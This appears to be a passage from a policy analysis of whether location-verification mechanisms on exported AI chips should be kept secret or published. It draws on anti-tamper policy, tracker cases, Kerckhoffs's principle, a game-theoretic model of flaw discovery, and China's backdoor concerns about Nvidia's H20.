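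The public directive sets out which officials are responsible and what they are trying to achieve, but it does not describe the features themselves. It makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for maintaining guidance on which anti-tamper information to classify, and for confirming before export that a system meets the anti-tamper requirements. Each weapons programme has a plan that sets out its protections and how the department will evaluate them and, where relevant, manage the keys.

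In a 2005 policy memo, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which administers foreign arms sales, reserved the government's right to put anti-tamper technology into the weapons it sells. The agency includes a standard note with its offers of equipment, so a foreign buyer can know that a weapon may contain such features without knowing what they are. Under DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, officials may share classified military information with a foreign government only when doing so has a clearly defined benefit to the United States. DSCA's *Releasability Policy* also requires the anti-tamper authority to approve the protection plan in writing during the review of a sale.

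The department does not rely on secrecy alone. The directive calls for people outside the programme that built the anti-tamper features to evaluate them for mistakes. According to AcqNotes' *Anti-Tamper*, a reference page on defence procurement, managers should also state how long the features are supposed to delay reverse engineering.

Secrecy has also made the Defense Department's own work harder. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 2008 that the Navy was building a shared database of critical technologies, which many officials saw as a way to identify what needed protection. The database was incomplete, partly because the Missile Defense Agency's information was classified above the level it could hold. Engineers without clearances could similarly be unable to read a classified annex on chip flaws.

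How far this practice supports secrecy for AI chips is debatable. Arms buyers are often governments that have signed agreements to protect what they learn, while AI chips go to private companies in large numbers and pass through resellers. Anti-tamper features also protect American technology inside the product, whereas a location check monitors the buyer. The practice is good evidence that experienced officials consider secrecy worthwhile when adversaries may obtain the hardware, but weaker evidence that secrecy works, because outsiders cannot compare the protected weapons with similar ones whose designs the department had published.

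### Hidden trackers and a staged inspection

The location trackers that US authorities put in some chip shipments show more directly how secrecy can help. According to Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), two people with direct knowledge said in August 2025 that the authorities used them only in selected shipments under investigation. Customs officers installed a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment in 1985, but tracking semiconductors this way is relatively new, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025).

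Each tracker works only until a smuggler finds it. Sources told Reuters that a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. A smuggler who stopped searching after removing the large ones would have missed the rest.

Some smugglers already knew about the trackers before Reuters published its story. Two resellers in China said they regularly inspected diverted servers for them. In a US criminal case from the same month, an affidavit quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia H200 chips. Publication may still have alerted less experienced smugglers.

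The smugglers still did not know which shipments had trackers. Suppose the authorities track 5 percent of a smuggling ring's shipments and the ring's searches miss one tracker in five (both figures are invented). The chance that a given shipment carries an undiscovered tracker is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent. Over 50 shipments, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. The authorities keep this advantage even if every smuggler knows that trackers exist, but they would lose it if the list of tracked shipments leaked, because the ring could avoid those shipments.

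The Super Micro case shows how smugglers may adapt to a check they expect. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the three men charged in 2026 include an executive and another senior employee. They allegedly staged an inspection using replica servers. If the allegations are true, the men knew that inspectors would look at labels and serial numbers, and prepared accordingly. An inspection that included an unannounced test might have been harder to stage.

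The case supports secrecy about inspection dates and samples more clearly than secrecy about methods. Inspectors could announce that they will always switch on some of the servers, and a non-working replica would still fail, but they should not announce which servers or on what day. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that an exporter or inspector ask a buyer at short notice to return particular chips. This check also depends on surprise and could operate under published rules.

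The allegations also show a limit of corporate confidentiality. Super Micro told Reuters in 2025 that it does not disclose the security practices that protect its operations. Such a policy can keep information from outsiders, but senior employees may already have it. If a manufacturer's own staff take part in smuggling, restricting access to the design might not make their attack any harder.

### How much time secrecy would have to buy

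The main objection to keeping designs secret is that secrecy only delays an attack, because the buyer has the chip. A smuggler can study it in a laboratory for as long as necessary and destroy a few chips in the process if that helps.

The objection is largely correct about the chip, but less so about the rest of the system. The choice of landmark servers, the time limits and the rules for flagging suspicious replies are stored on the verifier's computers, which the chip's owner cannot take apart. The owner can infer some of these settings from the messages the chip receives. But if BIS or Nvidia published them all, a smuggler could build a copy of the verifier and practice deceiving it in private. Without them, the smuggler has to do some of that practice against the real verifier, which can record the failed attempts. The verifier's operator can also change a time limit if it leaks, but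 nobody can make a leaked circuit design secret again.

Temporary protection can be enough if it lasts as long as the secret is valuable. Under the smartcard rules, an attack is "not practical" if it would take too long to be useful. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about that time, but prefers to judge each case separately. For example, an attack that takes a week is too slow if the bank cancels a stolen card's keys within days.

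AI chips also lose their advantage as better ones appear. Nvidia introduced its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2022 and its Blackwell generation in 2024, with improved models in between. But smugglers still seek older chips for some time after a new generation arrives. The H200 servers in the 2025 affidavit used Hopper chips, and BIS still used the H100 as a measure of restricted computing power in November 2026. A useful life of about four years is therefore a reasonable assumption for a rough calculation, though the true figure could be longer.

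Suppose a smuggler waits for a working attack before diverting any chips, and that with a published design the attack would be ready two months after the chips went on sale. The chips would then have 46 months of useful life left. The table shows how much of the remaining value further delay would remove. The middle column treats every month as equally valuable. The last column assumes that the chip's value halves each year, so the value left at month *m* is proportional to 2^(−m/12) − 2^(−4).

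| Extra delay from secrecy | Loss if every month is worth the same | Loss if value halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 6% |
| 4 months | 9% | 22% |
| 12 months | 26% | 54% |

The one-month row corresponds to a restricted design in the earlier Common Criteria example, and the four-month row to the minimum that critical knowledge would add. A month's delay would matter little to a patient smuggler. Four months could matter if chips lose value quickly, and a year would be a substantial gain under either assumption. But a company probably could not keep a design from a determined laboratory for a year after selling thousands of chips. The Common Criteria points do not settle this because they measure the effort an attack requires, not how long a design stays secret.

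The extra work would cost a large smuggler very little, and the delay would probably matter more than the expense. If another month of expert time and laboratory use cost $50,000 (an invented figure), that would be 5 percent of the value of a $1 million shipment, but less than 0.02 percent of the $300 million in servers at issue in the October 2026 arrest.

The time a defender needs depends on the repair. If a software update can fix the flaw, the flaw has to stay secret only until Nvidia has written the update and honest owners have installed it, which may take weeks or a few months. Smugglers may refuse the update, but the verifier can treat a chip that still reports the old version as suspicious. Keeping the flaw confidential for that long is feasible and could prevent real harm.

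If the flaw is in the chip's circuits, secrecy has to last much longer. O'Gara and colleagues point to the long lead times for changing AI hardware and bringing it into production, and a redesign might have to wait a year or two for the next generation of chips. Chips already sold would still be vulnerable for the rest of their useful lives, so the secret might have to last three or four years unless the verifier found another way to detect the attack. Commerce would have good reason to withhold the details of such a flaw, but would be unwise to count on smugglers not finding it in that time.

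## The case for publishing the design

Advocates of open design argue that if smugglers are likely to find a flaw whether or not anyone publishes the design, secrecy protects very little and discourages researchers who might have found and reported the flaw first. Versions of this argument go back to the nineteenth century, and in October 2026 two researchers gave it a mathematical form. The argument is strongest when someone can repair a reported flaw, which is often possible in software but less often in chips.

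### What Kerckhoffs asked for

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captures it. It is the best known of six requirements that Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*), listed in *La cryptographie militaire* in January 1883. The requirements were for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves indefinitely.

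Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" here to refer to the physical parts of a system, such as its code tables, dictionaries and machines, and not to the key. The French army then used a code dictionary, and the objection to it was practical. If many officers carried the dictionary, the army could lose a copy in any battle one of them fought in, even if every clerk was loyal. The army therefore had to limit the dictionary to its commanders-in-chief, which left their subordinates without one.

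A location check on exported chips has the same problem on a larger scale, because every buyer gets a copy of the mechanism. An online reference page, also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, quotes a security specialist who heard from a former official that one centre at the US National Security Agency routinely assumed the Kremlin would get serial number 1 of any new device. A similar assumption about Chinese laboratories and AI chips would be prudent.

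The principle covers what designers should assume about the enemy, but does not require them to publish the design. Nvidia could design a mechanism to survive disclosure, keep the design private and still comply. Kerckhoffs went further and wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone and neighbouring countries could copy. Officers who had studied code-breaking would then make fewer of the mistakes that let an enemy break even a good cipher. He complained that the lack of serious published work had left people badly mistaken about how strong their ciphers were. During the Russo-Turkish war, the ministry received a coded dispatch while the official in charge of ciphers was away, and a staff officer read it without the key in a few hours.

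Kerckhoffs also answered an early version of the argument that a secret only has to last as long as it is useful. Some authorities held that wartime orders stop being sensitive after three or four hours, so a cipher that resisted for that long would be good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. More importantly, an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. A flaw in a chip has a similar effect, because a smuggler who has defeated the security features of one chip can defeat those of others of the same model with much less work.

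Another of the six requirements is that users can change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe say in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this one. Petitcolas combines the two requirements into a general rule that a security system should have few secrets and that those secrets should be easy to replace.

Inspection dates and time limits meet this standard. But if the manufacturer builds a permanent signing key into the chip, nobody can replace the key after a leak, and the verifier can only stop trusting that chip. Publishing the design does not solve this problem, and it makes protecting the key more important, because the key is then the main thing an attacker lacks.

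### Designs, source code and extra layers

In Kerckhoffs's day, a cipher's design differed little from the finished product. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) point out in *Increased security through open source* that the difference is now very large. They say reviewers can usually find the logical errors in a published design, but source code will still contain bugs however hard people look. The case for publishing the design of a timing check is therefore stronger than the case for publishing all of its code. A reviewer can check in an afternoon whether the protocol uses a fresh random number each time, but might read the code for months and still miss a bug.

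Hoepman and Jacobs want developers to publish the code anyway. They distinguish three things that people often run together:

- Security is the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities.
- Exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on how much attackers know and how attractive the target is.
- Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do.

Publishing the code does not add bugs, so security stays the same at first. Exposure probably rises, because existing bugs are easier to see. Hoepman and Jacobs expect security to rise and exposure to fall later, as outsiders find bugs and developers take more care over work that others can read. They also argue that closed code may leak, and that even if it doesn't, attackers can find flaws in the finished program with standard tools. They cite evidence that developers released patches for open-source software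 almost twice as fast as for closed software.

Hoepman and Jacobs limit this argument to general-purpose computers and say that different considerations may apply to embedded systems, whose software is often hard to update. AI chips fall between the two. Nvidia can send updates to a data centre, but the owner may not be able to write a patch for the chip's security functions, particularly if the chip only runs code that Nvidia has signed. Outsiders could still report bugs, but everyone would have to wait for Nvidia to fix them. They also concede that it is possible no qualified person will ever read the published code, while attackers surely will.

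Advocates of publication can accept that secrecy has some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, accept that a company could build in the best available protections and also hide the design, which would give attackers the extra work of figuring out what it had done. The reference page that recalls the Kremlin assumption gives the example of British codebreakers, whose attack on the German Enigma machine was held up because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors. Common Criteria evaluators measure this kind of obstacle when they award extra points for a secret design.

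Hall and colleagues object to using secrecy as the main protection. They argue that it gives a false sense of security and that, in security engineers' long experience, hidden designs have tended to be weaker. One test of whether a location check relies on secrecy is whether Nvidia would have to abandon it if its design leaked. If Nvidia could keep using the check, secrecy was only an extra layer.

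A company can also publish the parts of a design that benefit most from review and keep the rest private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology chooses cryptographic standards through competitions in which entrants must publish full descriptions and anyone may attack them. Hall and colleagues note that companies then use the resulting methods in products whose designs are otherwise secret. A chip's location check could likewise use a standard signature method while the rest of its design stays private.

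Publishing assumptions also helps people react when one of them fails. Hall and colleagues mention a mathematical attack on an encryption method called SIDH. The people who discovered the attack pointed out at once that it also broke SIKE, a leading candidate for a new standard. If Nvidia published the assumptions about key storage that its location check relies on, outsiders who learned of an attack on similar storage could tell whether the check was at risk. Otherwise only Nvidia could tell, and it might have commercial reasons to delay saying so.

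### A model of who finds a flaw first

The case for openness has long rested mainly on professional experience. In October 2026, Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, published a game-theoretic model of one part of it, the worry that attackers will learn about a flaw in a closed system before defenders do. (Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper with Hall and Mundahl, so the two works are not independent.)

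The players are people who search for security flaws. Well-meaning players report flaws so that they can be fixed, and malicious ones exploit or sell them. Each player chooses one system to examine, or none. Examining a closed system carries a burden *k*, which could stand for time, equipment or legal danger, and examining an open one carries no burden. Park and Park define openness broadly, so an open system's owner may also pay researchers for reports or promise not to sue them.

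The first person to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. If several people examine the same system, player *i* wins with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / Σ_j w(s_j)

Here s_i is the player's skill, and w converts skill into a positive weight that increases with skill. The sum covers everyone examining that system, including player *i*. For example, if three people have weights of 1, 2 and 5, their chances are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. Each additional searcher lowers everyone else's chance, so a crowded system is less attractive.

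Park and Park assume that skill is distributed the same way among well-meaning and malicious searchers. The two groups differ in what they gain from finding a flaw first. A flaw can be worth a lot of money to a criminal, while a researcher who reports it may receive a modest reward and some professional credit.

In the simplest version there are two searchers, one open system and one closed system. Winning is worth V_B to a malicious searcher and a smaller amount, V_G, to a well-meaning one. A searcher chooses the closed system if

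V × (chance of winning there − chance of winning at the open system) > k

Suppose that *k* is 1, V_B is 10 and V_G is 2 (all invented). A malicious searcher will examine the closed system if doing so raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. A well-meaning searcher needs an improvement of more than 50 points. If the closed system is less crowded and offers an improvement of 30 points, the malicious searcher will go there, but the cost of entry will keep the well-meaning one in the open system.

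Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where a high premium can drive away careful customers and leave the insurer with those who expect to make a claim. In the two-person version, Park and Park prove that if a closed system has a winner, that winner is more likely to be malicious than the winner of an open system. They assume that the cost, *k*, is at most half of V_B. If it were higher, both searchers might ignore the closed system.

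The fuller version has many searchers, whose number varies at random around an average of λ. Winning a system of value V is worth z × V, where z is the searcher's personal motivation. Some well-meaning people can now be more strongly motivated than some criminals, but malicious searchers tend to have higher values of z. Formally, if H(z) is the share of a group with motivation of z or less, then H_B(z) < H_G(z) for every z above zero. A searcher chooses the closed system only if z is above a cutoff:

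z* = k / (V_C × P_C − V_O × P_O)

V_C and V_O are the values of the closed and open systems, and P_C and P_O are the searcher's chances of winning them. The cutoff can vary with skill, and if the denominator is zero or negative, no one at that skill level chooses the closed system. As the number of searchers grows, everyone's chances fall and the cutoff rises. The few who still choose to examine the closed system are then highly motivated, and a larger share of them are malicious.

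The table shows this effect for 100 searchers, 20 of them malicious. It uses an example from Park and Park's appendix, in which motivation follows an exponential distribution with an average of 2 for malicious searchers and 1 for well-meaning ones. The cutoffs of 2 and 4 are invented, and for simplicity they apply to every level of skill.

| Cutoff | Malicious searchers at the closed system | Well-meaning searchers at the closed system | Malicious share, closed | Malicious share, open |
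|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 40% | 15% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 65% | 18% |

Malicious people make up 20 percent of all searchers. At the closed system, they make up 40 percent of searchers with the lower cutoff and 65 percent with the higher one. The higher cutoff also leaves the closed system with about four searchers instead of 18.

### What Park and Park prove

Their main theorem covers any number of open and closed systems and applies to every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no searcher could do better by changing plans alone. If anyone examines closed systems, malicious searchers account for a larger share of the finds in closed systems than their share of all searchers, and a smaller share of the finds in open systems. These shares of finds give more weight to more valuable systems.

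The result just described does not mean that malicious searchers find most of the flaws in closed systems. If 20 percent of all searchers are malicious, it would hold even if they were first to find the flaw in only 21 percent of closed systems. The result also leaves out how often anyone finds a flaw. Malicious searchers could make a large share of the discoveries in a closed system, but it would still suffer few attacks if hardly anyone examined it.

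Park and Park therefore prove a stronger result that takes account of systems in which nobody finds anything. For any open system and any closed one, a well-meaning searcher is more likely to win the open system, and a malicious searcher is more likely to win the closed one. This result requires two more conditions:

- The average number of searchers, λ, must be large enough that somebody almost certainly finds a flaw in every system.
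- Among very strongly motivated people, well-meaning searchers must be clearly rarer than malicious ones. If h_G(z) and h_B(z) are the relative frequencies of motivation z in the two groups, h_G(z) / h_B(z) must be no more than some number χ, itself below 1, for every z above some threshold.

Under these conditions, the malicious share of winners at a closed system is at least β / (β + χ(1 − β)). If β is 0.2 and χ is 0.5, this minimum is one third. With the same β, the minimum exceeds one half only if χ is below 0.25, although the actual share may be higher than the minimum.

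The number of searchers required is often small. Park and Park calculated how many would be enough for 54 combinations of cost, skill and motivation, with β at 0.2. Fewer than 100 were enough in 48 of them, and the lowest figure was 6. The highest was 4,303, in a case where the two groups had almost the same motivation, the closed system was costly to examine and searchers differed widely in skill. These figures are deliberately cautious upper limits, so the true numbers are probably lower.

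Park and Park also mention a surprising weakness in the proof, which assumes that at least a few well-meaning searchers can examine an open system without effort. They think this is realistic because people sometimes find flaws by accident. But if examining the system takes everyone even a little effort, the proof no longer holds for very large numbers of searchers. The crowd at an open system can grow without limit if some people can search it effortlessly. Otherwise, crowding eventually drives all but the most strongly motivated people away from open systems too, and the mix of searchers becomes the same everywhere. Park and Park still expect open systems to be safer with realistic numbers of searchers, because a little effort changes the mix only slightly, but they have not proved this.

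### Exported chips and their few outside examiners

Outsiders can study the protocol of a location check on paper at almost no cost, but the hardware is much more expensive to study. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for one Nvidia H100, and a researcher may damage several while testing them. Some well-meaning people still have cheap access to chips, such as engineers at a data centre that owns thousands. If the owner lets them run tests, the condition about free entry may hold for software flaws. It is less likely to hold for attacks that destroy the chip, since few employers would allow those.

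Publishing a design is therefore only part of what would make a chip open in Park and Park's sense. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues in 2024 that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to test their products. When Baker and colleagues published their study in July 2025, Nvidia had no programme to reward people for reporting flaws. Even companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw. By comparison, the servers in the October 2026 smuggling arrest were worth more than $300 million. Hall and colleagues add that terms of service often forbid outside security research. If Nvidia published a design but its terms prohibited testing, the prohibition would deter many researchers but not smugglers.

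Researchers might also have good reason to study something else, since in the model they choose the work with the best prospect of a reward for the effort. A published location protocol would compete for their attention with phones, browsers and cloud software, and the model does not show that any particular open system will attract many researchers.

The smuggler's choice is different, because a group that already holds restricted chips must defeat the check on those particular chips. Park and Park consider a variation in which searchers can examine as many systems as they like. Everyone then examines all the open systems, and malicious searchers win their ordinary share, β, of them. When there are many searchers, the malicious ones win more than β of the closed systems, so the main result still holds.

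Whether secrecy would stop smugglers from looking for an attack depends on who they are. Avellar and Grunewald judge verification methods against three kinds of adversary: well-resourced entities linked to a state, commercial firms that buy through shell companies, and companies set up mainly to broker forbidden sales. A broker with no laboratory may give up on a secret mechanism and look for a corrupt inspector instead. A state-linked laboratory would probably study the chip anyway, since a working attack could be valuable for years. Secrecy would then deter brokers more than laboratories, but this advantage would disappear if a laboratory passed its method on to brokers.

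Pavlovic's point that attackers have limited ingenuity is only a weak reason to hide a chip's design from someone who owns the chip. Pavlovic accepts that reverse engineering usually works well enough that nobody should rely on it being hard, and then assumes that attackers can read the system's code. Attackers' limited ingenuity is therefore a reason to think they may miss a flaw even in a published design.

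Some proposals for AI chips already assume a very strong adversary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which could, among other things, verify a chip's approximate location. Under the proposal, the devices would be fully open source and able to resist tampering by states, though early versions may have to compromise on security. Designers can therefore aim to meet Kerckhoffs's requirement in AI hardware, but readers of the design could find real weaknesses in a first version that falls short.

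### Weighing discovery against repair

Park and Park end their analysis when somebody finds a flaw. To compare the two policies, we also have to consider what happens next. A simple formula can do this:

harm = F × [b + (1 − b)(1 − r)]

- F is the chance that anyone finds an exploitable flaw during the chip's useful life.
- b is the share of those discoveries that attackers make first.
- r is the share of the other discoveries that somebody repairs before attackers can use them.

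The formula gives the chance that attackers get to use a flaw. Under its assumptions, attackers always succeed if they find the flaw first. If a well-meaning person finds it first, attackers succeed only if the repair fails or comes too late, which has probability 1 − r.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that publishing the design makes flaws very likely to be found, but attracts enough researchers that attackers find them first only 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under secrecy. In both cases, 90 percent of the flaws that well-meaning searchers find first are repaired in time.

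| Policy | F | b | r | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Closed design, and attackers seldom find the flaw | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Closed design, and attackers usually find it anyway | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

For the open design, the calculation is 0.9 × [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1] = 0.41. Secrecy reduces the harm by more than half if it lowers the chance of discovery to 0.3, but increases the harm if it lowers that chance only to 0.8. The two policies are equally good when secrecy lowers it to about 0.65.

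Two people who agree about everything else could therefore still disagree about publication, because one expects a determined adversary to find the flaw even if the design stays secret. Park and Park's theorem cannot settle this disagreement. Its stronger result applies when there are enough searchers to make discovery nearly certain in both open and closed systems, and the advocate of secrecy denies that a closed chip would attract that many.

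The answer also depends on whether researchers respond to publication. If few people besides attackers took an interest in the published design, attackers might still come first 60 percent of the time. The harm from publication would then be 0.9 × [0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1], or 0.58, which is worse than secrecy in both rows of the table. Nvidia would have given attackers a better description of the target and received little help in return. The case for publishing is therefore much weaker if it doesn't include access to chips, legal protection and payment for reports for researchers.

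The formula leaves out one likely benefit of openness. Hoepman and Jacobs argue that engineers may make fewer mistakes if they know that others will read their work. If this lowered F for the open design from 0.9 to 0.7, the harm would fall from 0.41 to 0.32. That is still more than the 0.19 under secrecy, so even considerably more careful engineering would not make openness less harmful than secrecy if secrecy really kept the chance of discovery at 0.3.

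### When nobody can repair the flaw

The assumption that people repair 90 percent of reported flaws in time is generous for chips, since nobody can alter a chip's circuits once it is in use. Baker and colleagues note that some firmware can't be repaired either, because it is in read-only memory. If the only remedy is a new chip, they calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

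The next table keeps the other invented numbers and changes only r. The last column gives the value of F under secrecy at which the two policies do equal harm. If the true value is lower, secrecy does less harm.

| r | Open design | Closed, F = 0.3 | Closed, F = 0.8 | Equal harm at F = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

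If nobody can repair the flaw, r is zero and the formula reduces to harm = F. It then makes no difference who finds the flaw first, and secrecy is better if it lowers the chance of discovery even slightly. This is the strongest objection to publishing the design of chips that are already in use.

Reporting a flaw can still be useful when the chip can't be repaired. If BIS learns that smugglers could fool a certain chip model, it can stop relying on that model's replies and send inspectors instead. If only the smugglers know, BIS may keep accepting false replies for years. In the formula, r should therefore include any countermeasure that arrives in time to prevent the harm, and it may be well above zero even for a flaw in the circuits. Its value would depend on how many inspectors BIS had and whether it could get them into data centres abroad.

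Park and Park point out that AI tools have made the search for flaws much more efficient and opened it to more people. Human developers are struggling to check the results and issue fixes, so the backlog of unrepaired flaws is growing. Park and Park expect this to strengthen their theorem, since researchers have less reason to report flaws that nobody will fix, and criminals may find flaws easier to exploit. But their theorem does not cover repair. In the formula, better search tools make it harder for secrecy to keep F low, which favours publication, while slower repairs reduce r, which favours secrecy. With F at 0.8 under secrecy and r at 0.5, the two policies are almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.64.

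The timing of publication also matters. If a company publishes the design of a security component before it manufactures the chip, reviewers can find errors while the engineers can still change the circuits. Correcting the design at that stage may delay the product, but it does not require a recall. The cryptographic competitions also put public review before widespread use. If the company waits until it has sold a million chips, publication will expose the same errors when it can no longer correct them. The case for publication is therefore much stronger for the next generation of chips than for the hardware already in data centres.

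The first location checks under the Chip Security Act may consist largely of software added to existing chips. Nvidia could fix flaws in much of that software, so the case for publishing its design would be fairly strong. But the checks would still depend on the older hardware that stores the signing key, and reviewers might find a weakness there that no update could fix.

The security functions could instead go in a separate device. Baker and colleagues suggest this because a chip built for speed is hard to make secure, and any change to its security can delay or alter the whole product. A separate device could be simpler and have an open-source design that all parties had examined. If someone found a serious flaw, the owner could replace the device and keep the $30,000 chip, so a repair would be much more likely. For a location check, the verifier would also have to make sure that nobody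 had left the device in Malaysia and sent the chips to China.

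## Why buyers and foreign governments ask to inspect the chips

Buyers have a reason to want to inspect the security software on their chips, even if openness does nothing to stop smugglers. Without inspection, they have only the seller's word that the software checks the chips' location and does nothing else. They worry that the manufacturer, or the American government acting through it, could use the software against them. China's internet regulator raised this suspicion publicly in 2025, and buyers in countries friendlier to the United States may share it.

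### Telling a location check from a backdoor

A location check and a backdoor can look much the same from outside. In both cases a server abroad sends the chip a message, and the chip responds using code that only the manufacturer can change. A location check responds by signing a random number, while a backdoor might respond to the right message by copying data from the chip's memory or switching the chip off.

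Testing a chip may reveal a hidden function, but it can hardly prove that there isn't one, because the function may stay dormant until it receives a particular message. If that message were a 128-bit number, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years, while an engineer who could read the code might find the function in days.

How much an inspection should reassure the buyer depends on how likely it was to find a backdoor if there was one. Let p be the buyer's initial estimate of the chance that a backdoor exists, and q the chance that the inspection would find it. If the inspection finds nothing, the estimate falls to

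p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a chip contains a backdoor (the figures here are invented). If an inspection that would catch 80 percent of backdoors finds none, the estimate falls to 2.2 percent. If the inspection would catch only 5 percent, the estimate falls to 9.5 percent, which hardly justifies the effort. A denial from the manufacturer lowers the estimate even less, because a company that had installed a backdoor would deny it too.

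Buyers' reasons for inspecting the chips support giving access to buyers, but not necessarily to everyone. A large cloud company could read the code under a non-disclosure agreement and learn what it needed to know. Smaller buyers have no engineers to spare and would have to rely on someone else's review, which they could trust more if the reviewer were free to publish unfavorable findings.

### China's questions about the H20

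On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume selling the chip about two weeks earlier. The regulator said it was concerned that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025), and it demanded an explanation of their "backdoor safety risks". It also told Nvidia to submit "relevant proof materials" (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025).

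The regulator based its concerns mostly on statements by Americans. According to TRT World (2025), it cited US legislators' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and remarks by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It did not describe any test of an H20. The Chip Security Act, then a bill less than three months old, was apparently enough to cast doubt on a chip already on sale, even though no law required the H20 to have a location check.

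The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information when it summoned Nvidia, but a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, called the summons consistent with international practice, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

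The published demand did not specify which documents would count as proof. Convincing evidence would probably have to include the chip's firmware source code and circuit layout, and a way to confirm that the chips on sale matched both. But the Chinese government, which most wanted reassurance, is also the government whose access to chips the export controls are meant to limit. Nvidia would be giving one of its agencies much of what a laboratory would want in order to defeat the chip's security.

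In response, an Nvidia spokesperson said that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. That August, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip remotely) would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

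In its article, Nvidia recommends "independent validation" as part of good security but names no outside party that had examined the H20, so sceptical readers had no new evidence to judge by. Nvidia also says that optional software features under the user's control, such as a phone's location finder, are not hardware backdoors, a distinction it would soon need for its own tracking software.

### The dispute over kill switches

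American industry and cybersecurity groups have made related objections to any mechanism Congress might require. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and in allied countries, so anyone who found a flaw in the location check might learn where sensitive American computers were, or exploit the check to disable them. The center adds that older chips could keep the flaw even after the rules changed, and it cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, as a warning.

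Trade associations have focused on practicality and sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, reports their view that the technology needs to be validated at global scale before the law requires it. One association, the Information Technology Industry Council, argues that tracking requirements could make American chipmakers less competitive.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also says that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch. Its evidence is a clause in the Senate's 2025 bill that told the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. That reads too much into the clause, since studying a kill switch is some way from requiring one. But buyers could reasonably worry about where the study would lead. Under that bill, the government could have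 required additional mechanisms within two years if it judged them appropriate, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

Supporters reply that the bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause's examples are kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Action Fund also says that the bill "bans backdoors, kill switches, and spyware".

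This overstates the clause, which is a rule of construction, meaning that it tells officials and judges how to interpret a law. Commerce could not cite the Act as its reason for demanding a kill switch. But the clause would not stop Commerce from demanding one under another law that gave it the power, or stop Nvidia from adding one voluntarily. A ban would forbid anyone from exporting a chip with a kill switch, whatever the reason for installing it.

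The quoted clause also covers only features that hinder a chip. A hidden function that copied a customer's data without slowing the chip would be a backdoor, but the clause would not clearly apply to it. Congress could fix both problems by writing an actual prohibition. The final text of the defence bill may also differ from the clause that the Action Fund quotes.

The Action Fund has a better argument, that location software differs from a hidden, undocumented backdoor because it would be transparent and under the owner's control. It also says the software could not read the customer's data or affect the chip's performance. These claims may be true, but a buyer can confirm them only by inspecting the software. If Commerce or Nvidia kept the design secret, the bill's supporters would lose their best answer to the charge that they are creating a backdoor.

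Inspection helps only with doubts about what a mechanism does. A cloud company that objects to having a kill switch in its chips will still object after reading the source code.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

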